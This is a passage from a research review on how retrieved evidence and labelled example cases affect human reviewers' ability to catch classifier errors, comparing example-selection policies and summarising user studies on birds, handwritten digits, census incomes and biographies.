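- Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, tested two small language models on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The models had read every necessary paragraph in 55% of the cases they got wrong. The share was 85% on one dataset and 35% on another.
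- Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on the radiology questions. The retrieved text was relevant for 36% of their wrong answers.
- *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI systems, separates errors in the same way. One system gave 110 wrong answers, and it had sufficient evidence for only 15 of them, or 14%.

These figures are not directly comparable. Diehl and Lim count any answer that doesn't match the reference wording as wrong, while Wind and colleagues exclude retrieved text that contains anything off topic. Annotators also don't mark every useful passage. When Elbakian and Carton's models quoted little of the marked evidence, they could still choose the right label about two thirds of the time after the researchers deleted that evidence from the document. The remaining text probably supported the label too, although the models may sometimes have been right by chance or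 relied on information from their training.

The share of wrong answers that come with relevant retrieved text may fall as classifiers improve. In the radiology study, the text was relevant for 27 of the 61 questions that the smallest model got wrong, 3 of the 12 that GPT-5 got wrong, and 2 of the 13 that OpenAI's o3 got wrong. These counts are small, but the pattern makes sense because a stronger model misreads less, so more of its remaining errors come from missing evidence. A reviewer who sees only the same text would find those errors hard to catch.

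Larger models still misjudged evidence, however. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages and counted how often each answered "not enough information" for 215 claims that were either true or false. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave this answer 17 times, a related 122-billion-parameter model 28 times, and a model from another family 82 times. At least seven of the ten models gave it for 26 of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages contained enough information to judge the claims, so a person might have hesitated over many of the same ones.

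### When the search and the classifier share a mistake

The formula uses the share of wrong answers that have complete evidence, which can be much lower than the share among all answers. Suppose a search finds complete evidence for 80 of 100 cases and the classifier is wrong on 20. If search failures and classifier errors are unrelated, the reviewer will have complete evidence for about 16 of the 20 errors. If they tend to occur together, the reviewer might have it for only 6. For the same hypothetical reviewer as before, expected accuracy on the wrong answers then falls from 70% to 45%, although the search still finds complete evidence for 80 of the 100 cases.

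The search and the classifier can fail together when they use the same representation of the input. Suppose an embedding places "I need a towel to pick it up" among complaints about inconvenience, because most messages that mention needing a tool are about inconvenience. The classifier then answers "ordinary complaint", and a search that uses the same embedding returns the complaints about the stiff lid and the short handle. These examples match the classifier's answer but don't independently support it, because the same embedding error produced both the answer and the examples.

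A separate search avoids this problem, but the search and the classifier can still fail on the same claims. Pavlíček and colleagues used an embedding model unrelated to the judge. Even so, with the full Wikipedia store, the judge had complete evidence for about nine in ten of the claims it got right and only 52–74% of those it got wrong. Missing evidence causes wrong answers, so reviewers are more likely to lack evidence when the judge is wrong, which is when it would help them most.

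They also tested an agent in which the same language model chose the searches, picked the passages and gave the verdict. The agent found complete evidence for 98 of the 128 Wikipedia claims for which annotators had marked evidence, but kept it for only 85. The single search with separate software delivered complete evidence for 109, so letting the model choose the evidence for its own verdict left the reviewer with less. Nobody checked whether the agent dropped passages because they contradicted its answer.

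The Jevidence experiment is a harder test because that method relies on the classifier's own attention weights. If using the same model for both tasks were enough to ruin the search, the retrieved passages should contain much less of the evidence when the classifier's answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues split their 3,279 questions by whether the classifier was right. Jeff-1.1-Large was wrong on 201. Its five top-ranked passages contained an average of 85% of the marked evidence when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. Across eight models, the average for wrong answers ranged from about six points lower than for right answers to slightly higher.

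The match rate fell further when only the top passage counted. For a version built on a Qwen model, that passage matched the marked evidence for 86% of right answers but 69% of wrong ones. The averages also hide weaker results on some types of document. Gemma-4-12B made more than half its errors on financial reports, where Jevidence found the evidence easily. On questions about contracts, the top passage matched for 94% of Gemma's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, though there were only 30 of those. The questions also came with a document that contained the answer, so the experiment cannot show how well the method works when the evidence is missing.

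Evidence methods that depend directly on the classifier's answer were more fragile. Cheng and colleagues took 550 questions about financial reports and asked the classifier whether a proposed answer was correct. The proposal was the right number, a wrong number or just the letter x. The same table row or sentence settles the question in each case. Jevidence found it about equally often whatever the proposal was. Leave-one-out, which deletes one sentence at a time, did much worse with a wrong number or an x, in some cases by 60% or more. This is probably because a classifier would reject a baseless number with or without the decisive row, so deleting the row has little effect on its output.

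Diehl and Lim show that a model's earlier conclusions can also lead it to repeat a mistake. One question asked for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. A system allowed to retry found paragraphs naming his mother and her sister, but answered with the mother's name in all five attempts. Diehl and Lim's method makes a fresh call to the same model with only the question and the retrieved text. Without its earlier conclusions, the model could often answer correctly from that text. In a test that required searching 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, the fresh call increased overlap with the correct answers by 21 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with the answers given during the search.

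The shared mistake looks more serious with labelled examples. Schmaltz and Beam's exemplar auditing uses the classifier's own vectors to find the nearest stored case, and that case supported the classifier's answer for most of the wrong billing codes.

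## Choosing which labelled examples to show

An archive may hold thousands of labelled examples, but a reviewer has time for only a few. The selection policy determines which ones the reviewer sees. For the same case and the same wrong answer, one policy can show the decisive example while another leaves it out.

### Five policies and one test case

Let *x* be the new case, *ŷ* the classifier's answer, *D* the archive, and *D*(*y*) the examples in *D* with label *y*. Nearest(*x*, *S*) is the example in a set *S* closest to *x*, and Farthest(*x*, *S*) is the one farthest from *x*.

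| Policy | Examples shown |
|---|---|
| Nearest in the predicted class | Nearest(*x*, *D*(*ŷ*)) |
| Nearest overall | Nearest(*x*, *D*) |
| Nearest in every class | Nearest(*x*, *D*(*y*)) for every label *y* |
| Nearest in each probable class | Nearest(*x*, *D*(*y*)) for the *K* labels with the highest classifier scores |
| Persuasive | Nearest(*x*, *D*(*ŷ*)) and Farthest(*x*, *D*(*y*)) for the other label *y* |

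In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) use "justification" to mean showing the nearest example in the predicted class, and "neutral decision support" to mean showing the nearest example in every class while hiding the classifier's answer. They define the persuasive policy for the two-label case, use it only to test embeddings, and advise against it in practice.

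To compare the policies, take the message about the hot kettle handle again, and suppose the company has added labels for delivery and billing problems. The classifier gives "ordinary complaint" a probability of 55%, "safety hazard" 35%, "delivery problem" 7% and "billing problem" 3%. Its answer is therefore "ordinary complaint", which is wrong. The archive contains six messages:

| Stored message | Label | Distance |
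|---|---|---|
| "The kettle's lid is so stiff that I need a towel to open it." | Ordinary complaint | 0.8 |
| "I burned my palm lifting the kettle because the handle was too hot." | Safety hazard | 1.0 |
| "The kettle's handle is so short that I need two hands to pick it up." | Ordinary complaint | 1.4 |
| "The kettle arrived two weeks late." | Delivery problem | 5.0 |
| "You charged me twice for the kettle." | Billing problem | 5.5 |
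| "The toaster's plug gave off sparks." | Safety hazard | 6.0 |

The next table shows what the reviewer would see, with *K* = 2 for the probable classes and only the first two labels for the persuasive policy.

| Policy | Messages shown | Any safety hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in the predicted class | Stiff lid | No |
| Nearest overall | Stiff lid | No |
| Nearest in every class | Stiff lid, burned palm, late kettle, double charge | Yes |
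| Nearest in each probable class | Stiff lid, burned palm | Yes |
| Persuasive | Stiff lid, toaster plug | Yes, but the least similar one |

The predicted-class policy shows only messages from *D*(*ŷ*), which all have the label *ŷ*, so it can never show a counterexample when *ŷ* is wrong. Showing more messages doesn't help, because the next one would be the complaint about the short handle, which has the same label. The reviewer's only clue to the error is how poorly the examples match the new case.

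A search of the whole archive could have returned the burned palm example, but the stiff lid example is slightly closer. When the classifier and the search use the same embedding, the nearest case will often support the classifier's error, as it did with the hospital billing codes.

Showing the nearest message from every class guarantees that the right label appears, provided the archive has an example of it, but with 200 labels the reviewer would face 200 examples. Showing only the probable classes keeps the display short, but the right label is left out if the classifier ranks it too low. The persuasive policy does show a safety hazard, but it is the one least like the new message, so a reviewer who goes by resemblance will choose "ordinary complaint".

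### Examples from the predicted class only

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested several displays of this kind on photographs of 200 bird species. The 355 participants, who had no special knowledge of birds, each saw 30 photographs with the AI's label and confidence, and accepted or rejected each label. Half the labels were wrong. Before each decision, everyone also saw six representative photographs of the predicted species.

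One group of about 60 people saw nothing more. Another group also saw up to five of the new photograph's nearest neighbours, all from the predicted species. When the label was wrong, people who saw the neighbours rejected it 33.22% of the time, compared with 41.22% for people who didn't. The examples seem to have made the errors harder to spot.

Two other classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, compared parts of photographs, using different methods to match them. Each divided the new photograph into 49 patches and found the photograph's 50 nearest neighbours. It then reordered these neighbours by how closely their five best-matching patches resembled patches in the new photograph, and predicted the most common species among the top 20. Participants saw the top five photographs of that species, with boxes around the matching patches, such as the head in each picture. Two control groups saw the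 same kinds of display without the boxes.

The study reports some of the figures below. The others can be calculated from its published accuracy and acceptance rates, given equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

| Additional material on the screen | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 90% |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 33% | 96% |
| EMD-Corr photographs without boxes | 35% | 93% |
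| EMD-Corr photographs with boxes | 50% | 85% |
| CHM-Corr photographs without boxes | 39% | 93% |
| CHM-Corr photographs with boxes | 53% | 86% |

Plain neighbours raised acceptance of right and wrong labels by similar amounts, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 64.75% with plain neighbours and 65.50% without.

Most of the effect of the patch-based displays came from the boxes. Adding them raised the rejection of wrong labels by about 15 points for both classifiers and lowered the acceptance of right ones by seven or eight. With CHM-Corr's boxes, people were not only more suspicious but also better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They accepted right labels 39 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 31 points for people with no additional material.

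Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why people rejected more wrong labels with the patch-based displays. These displays contained more varied photographs, which gave people more to compare. The boxes also sometimes fell on the background, which may have made people doubt the match. Variety probably explains only a small part of the effect, because the control groups saw similarly varied photographs and rejected far fewer wrong labels.

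The comparison has a weakness because the groups judged different sets of photographs and saw errors from different classifiers. Some of those errors may have been easier to spot.

The results also differed in a parallel experiment with photographs of everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection covering 1,000 categories. People with no examples were the most accurate, at 81.56%, while people with plain neighbours reached 75.76%. The published rates imply that people with plain neighbours rejected about 56% of the wrong labels, compared with 71% for people with no examples. The boxes made no clear difference.

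One photograph of a tow truck was labelled "cab". Everyone who saw it without examples rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw it with retrieved photographs accepted it. Most people already know what a tow truck looks like, so the examples could add little and could more easily mislead.

### Typical examples instead of the nearest ones

When the classifier is wrong, the nearest examples from the predicted class may be the worst ones to show reviewers. A photograph that the classifier assigns to the wrong species probably resembles some unusual members of that species, and a nearest-neighbour search finds those. Typical members would make the mismatch easier to see.

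Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this idea with 98 native English speakers and handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. The classifier was wrong on half of the 36 test digits. Each digit came with three examples from the predicted class. One group saw the nearest examples and the other saw typical ones.

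To find typical examples, Ford and Keane first computed a median image *P* for each digit, pixel by pixel. They then identified the regions that contributed most to the classifier's recognition of that digit. Each candidate image *N* received the score

Σᵢ ‖*Mᵢ* ⊙ (*N* − *P*)‖²,

where *Mᵢ* is a mask that keeps region *i* and blanks out the rest. The score adds up the squared differences from the median image in the important regions, and the three candidates with the lowest scores appeared on the screen. The new image does not appear in the formula. It affects the score only through its predicted class.

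Participants rated how correct each prediction was on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions (lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Right predictions (higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The improvement on wrong predictions was only a third of a point, but it came with almost no loss on correct ones. Participants did not find the typical examples more helpful, nor did they trust the system more, so a company that chose its display by asking reviewers which they preferred could miss the difference.

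The digits were clean and centred, and a pixel-by-pixel median would be much less meaningful for photographs of birds in different poses. Still, the bird experiment fits the same explanation. All participants had already seen six representative photographs, and adding the nearest photographs led people to reject fewer wrong labels.

### Adding the other probable classes

Typical examples still come from the predicted class, so they can help the reviewer see that the label is wrong, but not what the right one might be. In *PCNN* ("probable-class nearest neighbours"), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a display with one photograph from each of the five most probable bird species. A comparison group saw five photographs of the predicted species. The 60 participants came from the researchers' own institution, and each accepted or rejected the labels of 30 photographs.

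| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Accuracy on all trials | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Share of labels accepted | 85.15% | 64.81% |

Participants caught more than twice the share of errors when they saw photographs of five species instead of only the predicted one. They also accepted right labels 11 percentage points less often, but they became better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong labels grew from 13 points to 29.

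The rise in overall accuracy depends on how often the classifier is wrong. About half the labels in the experiment were wrong, but the classifier's real accuracy on these birds was 88.59%. If people behaved the same way at that error rate, 1,000 photographs would give these results:

| | Predicted species only | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 886) | 806 | 707 |
| Wrong labels rejected (of 114) | 25 | 56 |
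| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 831 | 763 |

The five-species display would catch 31 more errors than the other display but also reject 99 more correct labels. It would be more accurate on average only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 29% of the photographs. Accepting every label would give 886 correct decisions, more than using either display. The five-species display therefore suits a review in which a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary rejection, or one limited to cases the classifier is likely to get wrong.

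The experiment also did not ask participants to name the right species, which a correct override requires. They only had to reject a wrong label. A reviewer shown only photographs of the predicted species would have nothing on the screen to suggest the right name.

Nguyen and colleagues report how often the right species is among the classifier's top choices, which gives an idea of how many classes to show. For their original bird classifier, the figures imply:

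| Species on the screen | Errors for which the right species is among them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 90% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few additions. Participants with five species on the screen still accepted half of the wrong labels, although the right species was probably there in most cases. Having the counterexample in view was often not enough to make them reject a wrong label, especially when two species look almost the same.

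Software can also use these photographs before a person sees them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second model, a comparator, to score from 0 to 1 whether two photographs show the same species. For each of the classifier's ten most probable species, their system takes the nearest photograph and multiplies the comparator's score by the classifier's probability.

For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the classifier gave these probabilities:

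| Species | Classifier | Comparator | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The right species moved from third place to first. Across the test set, the method raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%, but it took about seven times as long to run. The human experiment used this improved classifier.

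When the system reordered the top species using only the comparator's scores, it was right 87.72% of the time, compared with 60.20% when it used only the similarity between embeddings. An embedding can therefore be good enough to shortlist probable classes but not to choose among them. A review tool that printed the embedding distance beside each example might encourage reviewers to rely on this weak signal.

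The contrasting example could also come from the label a reviewer would probably choose, rather than the classifier's second choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's answer with the answer a person would probably give. Compared with explanations of the AI's answer alone, the contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. They did not use retrieved examples, but the same idea could guide which examples to show. If new staff often mistake burn hazards for ordinary complaints, the company could always show the nearest example of each, whatever the classifier's second choice.

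### When the classifier and the reviewer disagree about similarity

Most of these policies depend on the classifier's distances, which may not match a person's sense of similarity. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell butterflies from moths with 97.5% accuracy, but the examples it placed nearest to an image were often poor comparisons for people. Training rewards the classifier for separating the two classes, so it can place two butterflies close together even if they look very different.

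Liu and colleagues therefore collected human judgements of similarity. They showed people a reference image and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. Eighty people answered 50 questions each about butterflies and moths, which gave 4,000 judgements. Another 100 people answered 20 questions each about chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. Each answer is a triplet (*r*, *a*, *b*), in which the person judged that *a* looked more like the reference *r* than *b* did.

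They then trained a single network on both the labels and the triplets. Training tries to make this combined loss as small as possible:

λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × triplet loss

- **Classification loss** = −Σ log *p*(correct label), summed over the labelled images. It is small when the network gives the correct labels high probabilities.
- **Triplet loss** = Σ max(*d*(*r*, *a*) − *d*(*r*, *b*) + 1, 0), summed over the triplets, where *d* is the distance between two embeddings.

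Suppose the network places *a* at a distance of 3 from the reference and *b* at a distance of 2, the opposite of what the person said. The triplet adds 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 to the loss. If training moves *a* to a distance of 1 and *b* to 4, the sum is −2, so the triplet adds nothing. Because of the 1 in the formula, the triplet adds to the loss unless *a* is closer than *b* by at least 1.

Setting λ to 1 gives an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 0 trains the network on human similarity alone. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for the main results. To test the embeddings, they showed participants a new image and one labelled example from each class, without the classifier's answer, and asked them to choose a label.

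| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in each class, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest in each class, combined training | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary classifier | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, combined training | 97.8% | 90.0% |

For butterflies and moths, participants' accuracy was 17 points lower with the ordinary classifier's nearest examples than with random ones. Examples from combined training raised accuracy by 35 points over the ordinary classifier's examples. On the X-rays, the ordinary classifier's examples were about as useful as random ones, and combined training added 15 points. The participants' 79.1% accuracy on the X-rays is good for people with no medical training, but the ordinary X-ray classifier was right 97.3% of the time on its own.

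The examples from the other class seem to have caused most of the difficulty. With the ordinary classifier, the neutral and persuasive displays show the same example from the predicted class and differ only in the example from the other class. Accuracy on butterflies and moths rose from 60.5% to 79.5% when the farthest example from the other class replaced the nearest one.

Another test supports this conclusion. People compared the two networks' nearest examples from the same class as the test image. For butterflies and moths, they preferred the examples from combined training only 53% of the time, and for X-rays the preference was too small to distinguish from chance. A company that checks only whether its examples from the predicted class look similar could therefore miss the main problem.

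Liu and colleagues also used simulated viewers to find out where the improvement came from. They generated 2,000 images of fictional insects, in which head and body size determine the species and tail length and texture are irrelevant. One simulated viewer reached these accuracies with the nearest example from each class:

| Source of the triplets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 89.7% |
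| The viewer's own judgements, without those that contradicted the labels | 94.9% |
| The viewer's own judgements, only between insects of the same species | 96.0% |
| The labels, on the assumption that insects of the same species are more similar | 72.3% |

Judgements between insects of the same species helped as much as any others, even though they contain no information about the labels. Triplets made from the labels, which contain no information about perception, made the result worse. The gain therefore came from knowing what the viewer found similar.

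These experiments provide little evidence about wrong answers, because the classifiers were right on about 97% of the images. Sharing the classifier's sense of similarity can also help a reviewer only to a limited extent when the classifier is wrong. A reviewer who perceived the same distances as the classifier and always picked the label of the closest example would repeat the label of the nearest example overall, which usually agrees with the classifier. To catch an error, the reviewer has to notice something that the distance doesn't capture, such as the heat in the kettle message.

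### Persuasion and justification

A simpler way to find convincing examples would be to leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate model to retrieve examples that people find similar to the input. Liu and colleagues warn that this could mislead or even deceive the reviewer. The examples would come from a different representation than the one that produced the classifier's answer, so the result would be "persuasion rather than justification".

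In the kettle case, the classifier might answer "ordinary complaint" because of the words "need a towel". A separate search could then pick the ordinary complaint that looks most convincing to a person, perhaps one about a kettle that is "warm to the touch but fine to hold". The reviewer would assume that the classifier had relied on similar cases, even though that complaint had no connection with the answer. Combined training reduces this risk because the same network chooses the label and finds the examples.

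The warning matters most when every example comes from the predicted class, because a better search then only finds better support for the prediction, right or wrong. It applies less when the display shows the nearest example from every class. A search separate from the classifier would then improve the examples for every class and could avoid repeating an error in the classifier's embedding. Reviewers would still need to know that the examples do not explain the classifier's answer.

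Ford and Keane also found that people became more doubtful of wrong predictions when shown typical examples instead of the nearest ones. Choosing examples by something other than the classifier's distance therefore doesn't necessarily make wrong answers more convincing.

One of Liu and colleagues' simulated viewers judged similarity only by tail length and texture, the two irrelevant features. With combined training, this viewer chose the right species 76% of the time when it saw the nearest insect from each class. Under the persuasive policy, it was right every time, although it still ignored the relevant features. It succeeded because the choice of examples revealed the classifier's answer, which was always right in this simulation.

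The policy would pass on a wrong answer in the same way, because it would pair the most similar example of the wrong label with the least similar example of the right one. The 97.8% and 90.0% that people reached with it are therefore poor evidence that it helps them judge.

### What is known for text

All of these comparisons between selection policies used images. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) used text. Participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and one version of the task showed them labelled example reviews. But the study compared examples with other kinds of help, such as highlighted words, so it offers little guidance on which examples to choose.

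Some of the reasoning applies to any material. In an archive of messages, as in one of photographs, the predicted class contains no counterexamples, and the arithmetic of rare errors is the same. The effects on people may be quite different in size, because they can compare five photographs at a glance but have to read five messages and work out which details matter.

Training a text search on human similarity judgements could even make it worse. Many people might say the message about the stiff lid is more like the one about the hot handle than the hot pan message is, because the lid message also mentions a kettle and a towel. Training on those answers would move the lid message closer to the handle message. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with images, because people sometimes judged an example from the wrong class to be more similar. In their simulations, removing such triplets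 led to more accurate decisions. For text, the company could avoid part of the problem by asking staff which earlier message raises the same issue under its rules.

The boxes from the bird experiment would be easier to adapt. A tool could mark the matching words in each pair of messages, much as exemplar auditing already links a word in a new hospital note to a word in an old one. If the only marked words in the stiff-lid message were "need a towel", the reviewer would have good reason to doubt the comparison.

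## How reviewers use labelled examples when the classifier is wrong

A review screen can show the classifier's predictions on past cases beside the correct labels. Exemplar auditing stores both. In the kettle case, the message about the burned palm might appear with the note "Staff: safety hazard. Classifier: ordinary complaint." This earlier mistake gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the classifier's answer about the hot handle, even before comparing the two messages closely.

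### An experiment with incomes and professions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested a display of this kind with 26 people, many of them software engineers, data scientists or researchers. Half used nine details, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, to judge whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and judged whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

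Each participant went through three rounds:

1. Five practice cases, with feedback after each one.
2. Sixteen cases without help or feedback.
3. The same sixteen cases in a new order, with the classifier's answer on the screen.

In the third round, eight cases came with feature highlighting, shown as a bar chart for incomes and as coloured words for biographies. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with its true label and the classifier's prediction. Participants thought aloud during this round so the researchers could follow their reasoning.

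The classifiers were right on 80.8% of incomes and 75.4% of biographies in ordinary tests. Chen and colleagues deliberately included a higher share of errors in the experiment, so each participant saw ten right answers and six wrong ones.

| | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without help | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Classifier alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants with highlighting | 60.6% | 64.4% |
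| Participants with two labelled examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants did better with examples than they or the classifier did alone, which is called complementary performance. They must have done more than copy the nearest neighbour's label, because that would have scored only 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies. With only 13 participants per task, the improvement over no help was statistically significant for biographies (*p* = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (*p* = 0.07).

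The results look different when split by whether the classifier was right. The counts below combine both tasks. The same people made the unaided decisions on the same cases in the second round.

| Cases in the third round | Right unaided | Right with the display |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, classifier right (130) | 88 | 114 |
| Examples, classifier wrong (78) | 38 | 34 |
| Highlighting, classifier right (130) | 95 | 114 |
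| Highlighting, classifier wrong (78) | 31 | 16 |

Examples improved participants' decisions only when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, participants with examples made slightly fewer correct decisions than they had made alone. Highlighting did far more harm, reducing the number of correct decisions on the classifier's errors by about half.

No condition in the experiment showed participants only the classifier's answer. Participants might have made fewer correct decisions simply because they saw a wrong answer, so the figures can't show whether adding the examples reduced or worsened that effect.

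### Three routes to an override

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to identify three ways participants came to reject the classifier's answer. All three also sometimes led participants to reject correct answers.

The simplest way to reject a wrong prediction was to already hold a strong view about the case. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Highlighting seemed to interfere with such views. Some participants scanned the coloured words in a biography instead of reading the text, and one complained that the display made them "think less". The two examples appeared beside the case, so people could read the case first and ignore the examples if they were already sure.

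With examples, participants also examined the details, asking whether the neighbours were really similar to the new case and what any differences should mean. They sometimes learned something in the process. One participant had taken a person for a psychologist, then saw from an example that an organisation in the biography had to do with teaching, and changed the answer to "teacher". Another rejected the classifier's answer "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both examples, which were about professors. With highlighting, participants could only agree or disagree with the weight given to each word or detail. This led some to reject a right answer over a minor disagreement, such as a weight for occupation that seemed too low.

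Participants also looked for signs that the classifier was unreliable on the case they were reviewing. With highlighting, a few noticed that some weights supported the classifier's answer and others opposed it, but this was a poor guide to its reliability. With examples, most participants noticed when the classifier had misclassified the neighbouring examples. After seeing two such errors, most were eager to discredit its answer, and they often came up with their own explanation of what it had got wrong.

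The recordings can't show how much each route contributed, because people often combined them. But Chen and colleagues report how well the classifier did on the neighbours for every combination of first and final decisions, so the last route can be examined more closely.

### What the classifier's record on the neighbours revealed

The following recount adds up their figures for the 78 cases with examples in which the classifier was wrong.

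| Classifier's record on the two neighbours | Cases | Right unaided | Right with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Right on both | 33 | 13 | 9 |

When the classifier had misclassified both neighbours, the examples exposed a clear pattern of errors and helped participants, who made the right decision in 20 of 23 cases. In the other 55 cases, participants were right only 14 times, down from 23 without help.

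Two misclassified neighbours were also a very specific warning, since they never appeared in the 130 cases in which the classifier was right. A single misclassified neighbour was almost uninformative. The classifier was wrong on 22 of the 59 cases that had one (37%), which matches its error rate over the whole experiment. Two correctly classified neighbours were mildly reassuring, since the classifier was wrong on 26% of those cases. Participants seem to have been more reassured than that rate justified, because they caught only 9 of the 33 errors in these cases.

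The examples also helped participants correct some errors they shared with the classifier. RAIR and RSR leave these cases out. With examples, participants ended up right in 10 of 40 such cases, compared with 3 of 47 with highlighting. In 7 of those 10, the classifier had misclassified both neighbours.

These numbers are small, and the cases are not independent, because each participant contributed three of the 78 and several participants may have judged the same case. The neighbours' records were also not assigned at random. Participants were right without help on 65% of the cases in which both neighbours were misclassified, against 42% of the others, so part of the difference comes from those cases being easier. The pattern justifies a larger experiment, but a company shouldn't expect its reviewers to catch 87% of such errors.

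The signal also depends on how closely the classifier fits its training data, because the neighbours came from that data. A classifier that fits it perfectly would classify every neighbour correctly, so the display would look reassuring whether the new answer was right or wrong. The classifiers in this experiment misclassified many of the neighbours, so they evidently hadn't memorised their training data.

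To get an accurate record, a company needs predictions on cases that the classifier wasn't trained on. It could divide its archive into five parts and train five versions of the classifier, each on a different four parts. Each version would then label the part left out of its training, and the display would use those labels. Alternatively, the company could save the classifier's original answer to every new message and later add the label that staff settled on. This record would show real past mistakes, although some might come from an older version of the classifier.

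### Neighbours without labels

A much larger experiment found that nearest neighbours made people more likely to give up a correct answer. Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. Participants named the bird, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. The classifier was right on seven of the 12 photographs. One group saw only its answer. The other groups also saw highlighting, the two nearest training photographs, or those two photographs with highlighting on them.

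Casolin and colleagues did not label the photographs with either the true species or the classifier's predictions, because highlighting contains no such information and they wanted to compare the two styles on equal terms. Participants therefore saw two more pictures of birds and had to work out the species themselves.

| Display | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
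| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Two neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Two neighbours with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The neighbours apparently moved people towards the classifier's answer whether it was right or wrong. People corrected more of their own mistakes when it was right but gave up more correct decisions when it was wrong, and they ended with roughly the same accuracy.

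Some differences in the table are not statistically significant. For RSR, the significant result comes from combining the two groups that saw neighbours, whose average was 12.8 percentage points lower than that of the group with only the answer (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 24.6 points). The study reports no significant drop for the group with plain neighbours alone, and the combined groups did not differ reliably from the group with highlighting.

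The two groups with neighbours scored 16.6 points higher on RAIR than the group with highlighting (99% interval 0.3 to 32.9 points). Their difference from the group that saw only the answer was not significant on its own. Casolin and colleagues chose these comparisons after seeing the data and assigned a score of 50% to anyone with no relevant cases, so the exact sizes of the differences may be unreliable.

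For four of the five photographs that the classifier misidentified, both neighbours belonged to the species it had wrongly named. A participant who compared these neighbours with the reference pictures would have found two more birds that matched the wrong answer.

In a second part of the study, participants guessed the classifier's answer to four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the classifier was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had named, people guessed its answer correctly 33.6 percentage points more often with neighbours than with highlighting. Anyone who recognises the species in the neighbours can make this guess. The result shows that people could tell what the classifier would answer, but this is of little use for deciding whether the answer is right.

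### When experts trust a matching set

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, directly examined whether the neighbours match the classifier's answer. They recruited 136 people with some interest in birds and used a short test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. About half of each group saw the three most similar training photographs, again without labels, beside the classifier's answer. The rest saw a written explanation.

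Each participant judged 12 photographs, and the classifier was wrong on six. For half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, all three nearest neighbours belonged to the species the classifier had named. For the rest, at least two neighbours belonged to other species. In one case, the classifier misclassified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three neighbours were Tennessee warblers. An expert who recognised them would have had strong grounds to reject the answer.

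When the classifier was wrong, bird experts kept 57% of their correct first decisions if the retrieved photographs did not match its answer, but only 29% if all three did, a statistically significant difference. Wording such as "definitely" or "might be" beside the photographs had no measurable effect.

Whether the neighbours matched the classifier's answer made no significant difference to non-experts' RSR. This is weak evidence of no effect, because non-experts had identified only about one photograph in twelve correctly on their own and so had very few correct decisions to abandon. When the classifier was right, their RAIR was 26 percentage points higher if the neighbours matched its answer.

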